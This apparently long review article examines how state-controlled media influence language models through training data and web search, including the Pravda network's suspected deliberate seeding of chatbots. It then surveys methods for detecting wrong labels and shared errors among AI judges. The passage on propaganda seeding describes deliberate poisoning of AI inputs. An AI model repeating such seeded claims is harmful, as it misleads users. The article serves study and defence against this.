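These checks do not rule out every alternative explanation. Waight and colleagues point out that countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways, and that competition between newspapers may produce more negative news. A chatbot might also infer that someone who writes in Turkmen lives in Turkmenistan, and tailor its answer to what people there can safely say. Asking about the United States would not detect this. Censorship could also produce the same gap by removing critical articles. That would still be state control of the training text, but a search for scripted phrases would not find it because censorship removes text instead of adding friendly articles.

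The team acknowledges that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" but argues that state control of the media best explains all six results together. This is persuasive for China, because the text is in the training data, the models have memorised parts of it, and training on it shifts their answers in the expected direction. For the other countries, the team observed only the final step, a difference in the models' answers.

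Nobody outside the companies can measure the size of the effect, because that would require comparison with a commercial model trained without state media. The 1.64% probably underestimates the state's reach, since the team's collection captures only some forms of direct intervention and almost none of the indirect ones. But the scripted articles in the Llama experiment are more tightly controlled than most state-influenced text, so an average article may have less effect.

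The models in the original studies are now old, but the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication. On the project's website, *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases from memory. The stronger evidence is that they still complete state phrases more often than general web text, since larger models memorise more of everything. For the comparison of Chinese and English answers, *Model Audit* describes using a panel of six newer AI judges from five companies, one of them Chinese, instead of a single judge. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* presents a version of the cross-national study with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries, in which answers again favour those in power more where the media are less free.

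### Vaccine schedules

A government can shape what a model learns without controlling the press. Health ministries, for example, publish the ages at which children should receive each vaccine. Other sites copy the schedule in nearly the same words, and few other bodies publish competing official versions. Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each for one dose of one vaccine. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be when receiving each dose. Each answer either matches the country's schedule or does not, so scoring it doesn't require a judgment of favourability.

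Every model gave the American schedule most often, in 65% to 78% of its answers. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States. Among the 487 recommendations that differ, the local answer was more likely when the country had a larger share of its language's speakers. GPT-4o had an estimated 8% chance of giving the local answer for a country with 60% of the speakers, and about 17% for one with 98%.

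The team interprets this as a sign that institutions other than state media influence models, especially when they produce nearly all the text in a language. It is just as important that both figures are low. Even in the best case, a parent who asked in the national language would usually have received an age other than the one the country's doctors use. The American recommendation isn't false, but it becomes a wrong answer when the model omits "in the United States".

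### Which news sites still admit crawlers

How much state media a corpus contains depends partly on which publishers let AI companies collect their pages. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues released WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages, with their paper *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They extracted the articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open pretraining corpora that also draw on Common Crawl. Each outlet's independence rating comes from State Media Monitor, a database of state-media outlets. The dataset counts both editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, as state media.

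In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The increase came in two jumps. In 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while pages from independent ones held steady. In 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, and controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers starting to block web crawlers. Many independent newsrooms block them because they want payment for their work, which matters less to state outlets that are publicly funded and want the widest possible audience.

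Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose to 93% mainly because independent public broadcasting shrank. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these totals by each group's share shows that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

The rise also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

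State media make up a far larger share of the text in some smaller languages. The table gives examples from FineWeb-2, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of state-media pages | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
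| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

A high share of publicly funded text is not a problem in itself. Much of the text in both Norwegian Nynorsk and Uyghur is publicly funded, but the Nynorsk pages all come from outlets with editorial independence.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues report a share of 0.2%, while the earlier study by Waight and colleagues found 1.64%. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared, and only 12% of their matches came from known government or news sites. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which matches Li and colleagues' figure. The exact agreement is partly luck, because the corpora and the lists of outlets differ, but it suggests that counting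 by web address misses most of the official text in circulation.

The dataset also shows that one government can publish far more than another about the same dispute. Li and colleagues' sample of English articles from government-controlled outlets had 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. The Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most topics related to Crimea. They describe the peninsula as rejoining Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets describe Russia as annexing it. Private newspapers also write about Crimea in English, so the two versions don't appear in that ratio in a model's training data. In a language with few other publishers, the ratio in the training data might be closer to the one in this sample.

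### Retrieval is a separate route

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. They add the text they find to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Li and colleagues tested the effect of such searches by asking four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, with access to different collections of state media. When a model could search only state media from the country whose language the question was in, its answers moved towards that country's claims. The outlets' English articles, which are written for foreign readers, had the strongest effect. Giving a model access to all the claimants' state media at once made its answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate.

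Accuracy here means agreement with Wikipedia. It fell in 8 of the 16 settings with state media, rose in 2 and barely changed in the rest. With Wikipedia as the collection, it rose in 7 of 8 settings, as expected, since Wikipedia supplied both the evidence and the answers used for scoring.

These results show how a model responds to propaganda in its input, but they are not evidence about what it learns in training. The difference matters because a company can remove a website from its search index in a day, whereas a claim that a model learned in pretraining stays in its parameters.

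### The Pravda network

Waight and colleagues think the influence they found has so far been unintentional, because Beijing wrote for Chinese readers and crawlers happened to collect the text. Others believe Russia is already publishing text for crawlers to collect. They mainly suspect the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024.

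McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, says state-backed outlets increasingly imitate real media, "often with the primary purpose of infecting the AI models with false claims" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). The evidence that the Pravda network has this purpose comes mainly from its own sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in 2025 that they publish more than three million articles a year. It also found that the sites were so awkward to use, and had so few human visitors, that machines seemed the likelier audience. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

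A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), tested four chatbots and found much lower rates, with false claims in about 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%. The references appeared mostly on topics that reliable outlets had written little about. NewsGuard's rate was higher partly because it based its questions on the network's false claims and phrased some of them to invite agreement.

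A chatbot that cites a Pravda page has found it through a search, so neither test shows that the network has changed what any model learned in training. The sites' design is also weak evidence that their operators intended to seed training data, because publishing in bulk for few readers would also suit someone trying to climb ordinary search rankings, or a contractor paid by the article. Searching open corpora for the network's pages, then running a memorisation test like the one for Chinese state media, would show whether its text has reached the models. Intent is harder to establish, and would probably take documents or testimony from the people who run the sites. For now, it is reasonable to suspect the Pravda network of deliberately seeding training data, but there is better evidence that it reaches chatbots through search than through training.

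## Which wrong labels can be found from the dataset alone?

Searching for a ministry's phrases works only if someone already suspects the ministry. Most methods for finding wrong labels don't need a suspected source, and they usually don't need checked labels either. They train a model on part of a dataset and look for labels in the rest that conflict with the model's confident predictions. If a thousand photographs of cats are labeled "cat" and another is labeled "dog", a model trained on the thousand will probably classify the other one as a cat.

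A model used to check a label must not have been trained on it. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) points out that a large neural network can memorise even random labels. A model that has memorised a wrong label would repeat it. To avoid this, developers can use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train a model on three, and use it to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeat this with a new model for each part, so that every example gets a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on its label.

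Finding wrong labels from the dataset alone relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar examples. If every source makes the same error, the model learns the error and its predictions match the wrong labels.

### Confident learning

A low probability for the recorded label is a crude signal, because models are more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, deal with this by giving each class its own threshold. Their method, available in the free software package cleanlab, has five steps:

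1. Use cross-validation to get the probability $\hat{p}(j \mid x)$ of every label $j$ for every example $x$.
2. For each label $j$, average that probability over the $n_j$ examples that carry the label. The average is the threshold for the class:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x:\, \tilde{y} = j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

3. Infer a label for each example by choosing the label whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, take the most probable. If none does, leave the example out.
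4. Count the examples in a table of recorded against inferred labels. Wherever the two differ, the recorded label is suspect.
5. Rank the suspects by how far the recorded label's probability falls below that of the best alternative, then review or delete them.

Suppose a dataset contains seven claims. Four are labeled "true", and the model gives them probabilities of being true of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The threshold for "true" is the average of these, 0.625. The other three are labeled "false", with probabilities of being false of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so the threshold for "false" is 0.8.

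| Recorded label | Inferred "true" | Inferred "false" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "False" | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The method flags only the fourth "true" claim, because its probability of being false is 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8. The last "false" claim has a probability of 0.6 of being false and 0.4 of being true, so it reaches neither threshold. To estimate the error rate, the method scales each row up to the number of examples with that label, so the 2 in the "false" row becomes a 3. One label in seven, or 14%, is then probably wrong.

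The thresholds make the method cautious about flagging labels. If the dataset had a fifth claim labeled "true" with a 0.4 probability of being true, a rule that always picked the more likely label would flag it. Confident learning would not, because the claim's 0.6 probability of being false is below the threshold for "false".

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the model's probabilities aren't too far off and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Institutional bias breaks the second condition, because the chance of error then also depends on the group. In the earlier hospital example, the records miss 40 of the 100 ill patients in group 2. Even a model that can tell ill patients from healthy ones perfectly will give ill patients in group 2 only a 60% probability of the label "ill", since only 60% of them carry it. Across both groups,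 the threshold is 0.85 for "ill" and 0.97 for "healthy". The 40 missed patients have probabilities of 0.6 for "ill" and 0.4 for "healthy", both below the thresholds, so the method flags nobody.

The threshold for "ill" drops to 0.6 when the method runs on group 2 alone. The predictions for the missed patients just reach it, so the method flags all 40. Real predictions scatter around the threshold, so a real audit would catch only some of these patients. But an auditor who suspects the right group can find errors that the method misses when the groups are pooled.

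### How many flags are real errors?

The best-known test of confident learning is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The table shows six of the datasets.

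| Dataset | Flags reviewed | Confirmed as errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the team estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The true rate could be higher because nobody reviewed the labels that the method had passed. In ImageNet, the 2021 audit found errors in 5.8% of the validation images, while annotators who later checked all 50,000 from scratch found errors in 11.1% (Guo, 2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*). The gap gives only a rough idea of how many errors the method missed, because the two audits defined an error differently.

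A more powerful model is not necessarily better at detecting wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabeled ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, larger models predicted the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned the datasets' systematic mistakes.

Researchers measure misses directly by planting errors and counting how many a method finds. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images (*Adaptive Label Error Detection*, 2026). On chest X-rays of suspected pneumonia, more than 90% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong, but it found only 42% of the planted errors with one type of network and 17% with another.

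Their alternative, ALED, uses the numbers the trained network computes just before its final decision. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to these numbers for each class and flags an example that is at least twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under its own. On the same X-rays, ALED found 85% and 80% of the errors, and about four in five of its flags were correct. Its advantage was smaller when the networks had not first trained on a large general image collection. Every method did badly on a breast-ultrasound set with 546 training images. With networks that had this earlier training, confident learning found none of the errors in that set, and ALED found at most 7%.

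Goswami and colleagues compared four detectors of wrong labels on images, text, tables and time series, and ranked confident learning last. The strongest, SimiFeat, checks whether an example's label matches those of its nearest neighbours and does not need a trained classifier. Errors that depended on an example's class or features were harder to find than errors scattered evenly. Cleaning the data made little difference to the final models' accuracy, because most of the planted errors had barely reduced it in the first place.

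Natural mistakes are also harder to find than planted ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests a recent detector on versions of CIFAR-10 with both kinds. The probability that the detector ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one was 0.995 for random flips and between 0.900 and 0.972 for mistakes that people had made. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, it was 0.993 for random flips and 0.912 for people's mistakes. These scores are high, but people's mistakes in labelling images are very different from the errors in a police force's arrest records.

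### Answer keys for language models

A wrong answer in a language model benchmark's key works like a wrong test label. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent failures are mistakes in the key or the grading. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined 152 cases from three benchmarks drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 to errors in the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. Removing flawed questions and repairing the grading raised average scores by 46 percentage points, to between 85% and 95%.

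Not all of those 148 cases involved a wrong label. On two benchmarks, the main problem was a rule-based program that graded the answers. On the third, UGPhysics, 18 of the 22 audited cases were faults in the benchmark itself. The 97% is a share of the audited cases, not an error rate for all the questions.

The developers of Jais 3, an Arabic language model, made this kind of audit routine. They reviewed every question for which at least one of several strong models gave an answer that didn't match the answer key, since either the model or the key could be at fault (*Jais 3*, 2026). The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%), ranging from 0.6% of a set about culture to 18.2% of a medical set. A question with a wrong key would escape review if all the models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

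Automatic signals alone miss more flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looks for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice options. On 373 questions that experts had also reviewed, the signals caught between two and four of the nine flawed ones. Nine is too few for a firm estimate, and the paper recommends using the signals only to decide which questions people should read first.

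### Tracing a mistake back to its training examples

Confident learning tests whether a label fits the examples around it. An influence function estimates how much each training example contributes to a particular mistake by the model. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each example in turn, retraining the model and checking whether the mistake goes away. With thousands of examples, this would take thousands of training runs, so influence functions approximate the result from a single trained model.

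Let $\theta^*$ be the trained model's parameters and $L(x, \theta)$ its loss on an example. If developers give training example $x_j$ slightly more weight, $\epsilon_j$, the loss on a test example $x_k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL_k}{d\epsilon_j} \approx -\nabla L(x_k, \theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x_j, \theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which moving the parameters increases the loss on that example. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around $\theta^*$, and therefore how far a small push moves the parameters. A positive result means that the training example increases the test loss.

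Suppose a model has one parameter, $H$ is 2, the test example's gradient is −3 and the training example's gradient is 2. Raising the parameter would reduce the loss on the test example, but the training example pulls the parameter lower. The influence is $-(-3) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 3$, so the training example is harmful. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, deleting it would reduce the test loss by about 3/1,000.

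Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether these scores could expose label bias. They kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST, about 5,900 training images of each, and relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. They averaged each training image's influence across the test images the model got wrong. A cut-off of 0.5 flagged almost 90% of the false 4s and only 0.4% of the correctly labelled images. By those figures, about 96% of the flagged labels were wrong.

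The result was much weaker on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The team relabelled 20% of the patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as not having it. The false labels still tended to score higher, but many correct labels scored just as high. For one misdiagnosed X-ray in the paper, three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. Others among the ten were scans with odd patterns or artefacts, whose labels were no less reliable than usual.

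Part of the problem is that the Hessian takes so much computation. The X-ray network has 11 million parameters, so the full matrix would have about 120 trillion entries. The team computed it for the last layer only, which leaves out whatever the earlier layers learned.

The test is also easier than the real problem. The "group" with bad labels was a whole class, the 9s or the patients with effusion, so the errors depended only on the true class, as confident learning assumes. If doctors overlooked effusion mainly in one ethnic group, the errors would depend on ethnicity as well. The method also needs test examples with correct labels. If the test labels had the same bias, a model that correctly diagnosed effusion would be counted as wrong, and the correct training labels would score as harmful. The same requirement applies when researchers use influence functions on preference data for chatbots.

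### The direction of an error

Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to measure which group's labels are suspect and in which direction they are wrong. Their labels are outlines of objects, such as tumours, in images, and each outline marks every pixel as inside or outside the object. An annotator can consistently draw the outline too tight or too loose for some patients.

The method compares each pixel's recorded label with the model's confident prediction. An image's error rate is the number of disagreements divided by the area that either the outline or the prediction covers. To get the directional rate, the method subtracts the number of pixels the annotator seems to have left out from the number wrongly included, and divides by the same area. If an outline covers 80 pixels and the model confidently predicts those 80 and 20 more, the error rate is 20% and the directional rate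 is −20%. Averaging these rates by group shows which groups have more errors and whether their outlines tend to be too small or too large.

In one experiment with 30,000 photographs of faces, the researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women. The estimated error rate for men stayed around 3%. For women it rose from 3.1% with no tampering to 9.3% when they shrank a quarter of the outlines and 15.0% when they shrank half. The directional rate fell to −6.1%, correctly indicating outlines that were too small.

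A standard fairness check was misleading on the same data. It compares how closely the model's outlines overlap the recorded ones for each group. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between men and women narrowed from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points. Measured against the original outlines, the gap had grown from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

When the team shrank every woman's outline, however, the confident-learning signal weakened too. The directional rate moved back to −2.9% because the model had learned that women's outlines are small and no longer flagged them. An auditor who looked only at this figure would have mistaken the worst case for a milder one.

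The method also performed poorly on photographs of skin lesions. Before any tampering, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for people with darker skin and 13.9% for people with lighter skin. Annotators may have outlined lesions on darker skin less accurately, or the model may be worse at detecting them. Either could explain why the model disagreed with the labels, so Parikh and colleagues recommend expert inspection before anyone treats one group's labels as the cleaner reference.

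### Language models as label checkers

A language model can check labels without being trained on the dataset. Because it learned from other data, it can flag an error that is repeated throughout the dataset, unless it learned the same error in pretraining.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested this on four datasets whose labels say whether a short text is consistent with a source passage. They drew 160 examples from each dataset and gave them to four language models, using four differently worded prompts with each model. For each example, they averaged the 16 probabilities to get the models' joint answer and its confidence.

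Two of the researchers then judged every example on which the models and the original label disagreed. They worked separately, in shuffled order, without seeing the original label or the models' answer. They agreed with each other on 76% of examples at first and on 93% after discussing their differences. One source passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016. The dataset had labelled the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" inconsistent with the passage, but the researchers judged it consistent, as the models had.

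| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. Across all four datasets, a little under half of the disagreements were label errors, so automatically replacing every disputed label with the models' prediction would have made the labels slightly worse overall. When the models were more than 95% confident, however, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

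Correcting the labels also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4 moved from third to first of nine. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on examples from these datasets, dropped from second to eighth, which suggests that it had learned to reproduce their labelling errors. But Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the language models agreed with it, so any error the models shared with the annotators remained in the corrected labels. These remaining errors favour language models in the comparison.

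Newer models still miss many errors, and their success rate on one dataset is a poor guide to their success rate on another. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check image labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both models flagged it. On ImageNet images that many classifiers had failed, 86% of the labels flagged by both models were wrong, and these included 68% of the errors. On randomly chosen images, those figures fell to 68% and 47%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs, a human annotator found 14 wrong labels among 140, and the two models together caught one.

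Models also differ in how readily they flag a label as wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an audit of chatbot preference data, one model confirmed 191 errors, but models from three companies agreed on only 38 of them.

### Wrong labels and hard examples

Each method flags labels as possible errors when they conflict with a model's predictions, but correct labels on unusual examples also conflict with them. Northcutt and colleagues found that confident learning had flagged a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine and a view of a runway from an aeroplane's cockpit. Both images were labelled correctly but looked unlike the rest of their class.

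Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and compared their failures with the complete relabelling. One classifier, ResNet-50, failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. These figures imply that a list of its failures would contain about 63% of all the wrong labels in the dataset, but about seven in ten entries would be false alarms. Requiring more classifiers to fail on an image before flagging it makes each flag more reliable but misses more wrong labels. All 66 failed on only 3.8% of the images, and 61% of those had a wrong label, but this shorter list would contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

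Even when all 66 models rejected a label, it was correct 39% of the time. In most of those cases, the image showed several objects and the label named one of them. But 11% of all the rejected labels were correct labels for images of a single object that no model recognised. A model has the most to learn from these examples, and an automatic clean-up would delete them.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that finding more errors is usually worth some false alarms, because a large dataset contains plenty of similar examples to replace a good one deleted by mistake. In their test, cleaning the pneumonia data with ALED cut the final model's errors by 34%, compared with 6% for confident learning. The argument holds for common examples but not for rare ones, which have few substitutes. If a small group of patients has an illness that looks different on a scan, cleaning could remove most of the group's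 correct labels.

The methods make this mistake for different reasons, which follow from what they assume.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Main cost | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | The dataset and any classifier | Errors depend only on the true class | Several training runs | An unusual member of a class |
| ALED | A trained network's internal values | Each class forms one compact cluster | One training run; two classes at a time | A correct example far from its cluster |
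| Influence functions | A trained model and correct test labels | The approximate Hessian is accurate enough | Gradients for every example, plus the Hessian | An odd image that pulls the model off course |
| Language models | A clear description of the task | The models know the right answer | Model fees and expert review | A case the models misunderstand |

Nahum and colleagues estimate that labelling with a language model costs 100 to 1,000 times less than labelling by people. A model can therefore check every label cheaply, but having experts review the labels it disagrees with still costs the same per case. With a fixed review budget, the choice of method mostly determines which labels the experts see. They should also review a random sample of unflagged labels to estimate how many errors the method missed.

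## How can an error that every source shares be exposed?

Suppose a dataset contains a thousand statements about who shot the Polish officers at Katyn, and all of them name German troops. A model trained on some of them will predict the same answer for the rest, so confident learning flags nothing. If 50 statements named the Soviet secret police instead, the method would probably flag those 50, even though they are correct.

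Comparing labels from several newspapers, annotators or AI models works well for finding errors when the sources make their mistakes independently, but it can fail completely when they don't.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

The standard way to combine labels from several raters comes from medicine, where doctors who examine the same patient may record different findings. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the true answers are unknown. The method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, then alternates between two steps.

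In one step, it treats the raters' error rates as known and works out how probable each true label is. For item $i$ and possible true label $k$,

$$p(y_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_{m} \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

where $z_{im}$ is the label that rater $m$ gave, $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose true label is $k$, and $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ is the probability that rater $m$ records $j$ when the truth is $k$. In the other step, it treats those probabilities as known and re-estimates the error rates:

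$$\theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im}=j} p(y_i = k)}{\sum_i p(y_i = k)}$$

It also resets $\pi_k$ to the average of $p(y_i = k)$ over all items. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives these formulas for AI raters and recommends the method when raters' error patterns differ.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities together assumes that they err independently. Once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake must make another's no more likely. A simple case shows how much the method gets out of this assumption. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and rater $i$ is right with probability $a_i$ whichever answer is true. If $A_{12}$ is the share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree, then $2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$, and likewise for the other pairs. Say raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of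 items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3, and nobody has had to look up a single answer.

But 0.64 has two square roots, so the agreement rates fit equally well if the three raters are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes the same ambiguity in the general model for two labels, and resolves it by assuming in advance that a particular rater is informative. That assumption is safe on most subjects, but it may be false on a subject where a government has misled nearly everyone, and the raters' agreement would not reveal this.

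The method recovers more true labels than majority voting in favourable conditions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated annotators. With three labels per item and no deliberately bad annotators, it recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. When annotators' errors depended on the true class, its lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points, because it estimates separate error rates for each class, which majority voting cannot do.

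### When raters share their mistakes

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, at least two of them are right on 89.6% of items ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2$). All three agree on 52% of items, and only about 1.5% of those answers are wrong.

Now suppose all three raters copy a single source that is right 80% of the time. They agree on every item, including the 20% they get wrong. Because every pair agrees 100% of the time, the formula above gives each rater an accuracy of 100%, even though the second and third raters add no information.

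Partial copying can also reverse an answer. Suppose raters 1 and 3 are each right 80% of the time and always agree because one copies the other, while rater 2 works alone and is right 90% of the time. Raters 1 and 3 say "true" and rater 2 says "false". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a calculation that assumes independence gives odds of $4 \times 4 \times \tfrac{1}{9}$, or 16 to 9, in favour of "true". But raters 1 and 3 provide only one independent judgment between them, so the correct odds are 4 to 9, and "false" is more likely to be correct. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with three AI raters, in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label even though the calculation uses each rater's true accuracy.

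Real AI raters share a great many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of these concern inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and use the majority label of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two responses is better. To measure the overlap, Kohli averaged the correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of every pair of models and calculated how many independent votes the $k$ models were worth:

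$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

On the MNLI dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models of this kind would never raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Dawid and Skene's method | Best single model | Expected majority if errors were independent |
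|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column already allows for some items being harder than others. On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent raters of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

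Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the reference was a majority vote. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

Using models from different companies did not help much either. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, so more accurate models may be less useful as independent checks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below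 the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

Suppose three agencies report the death toll of a flood as 100, 110 and 120. If 110 people died, the agencies' errors are −10, 0 and +10. If 1,110 people died, the errors are −1,010, −1,000 and −990. The reports, and therefore the differences between them, are the same in both cases.

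Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state this in general form. Let $f(x)$ be the truth about example $x$, and let supervisor $j$, meaning any imperfect source of labels, report $g_j(x) = f(x) + e_j(x)$. Choose any function $h$, add it to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error:

$$(f + h) + (e_j - h) = f + e_j = g_j$$

Every label stays the same. The supervisors' disagreements show how their errors differ, but never what the errors have in common. Unlimited further examples don't change this, because $h$ can be as complicated as needed to fit the data.

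Li and Cai regard that argument as elementary. They mainly study what happens to a "student", a model trained on the supervisors' labels. Earlier theory had shown that a student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent. For instance, a student that sees only patients' ages cannot learn an error that depends on their postcodes, unless age and postcode are related. The supervisors' accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the student will be. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

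This filtering offers little protection against false official claims, because they are tied to particular topics, such as Katyn, that a language model can easily recognise.

A developer also cannot find out by experiment how much of the supervisor's error the student has filtered out. Li and Cai construct two supervisors whose labels are compatible with two different truths. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error one point higher than the supervisor's under one truth and three points lower under the other. The labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so the developer needs some checked labels to tell the cases apart.

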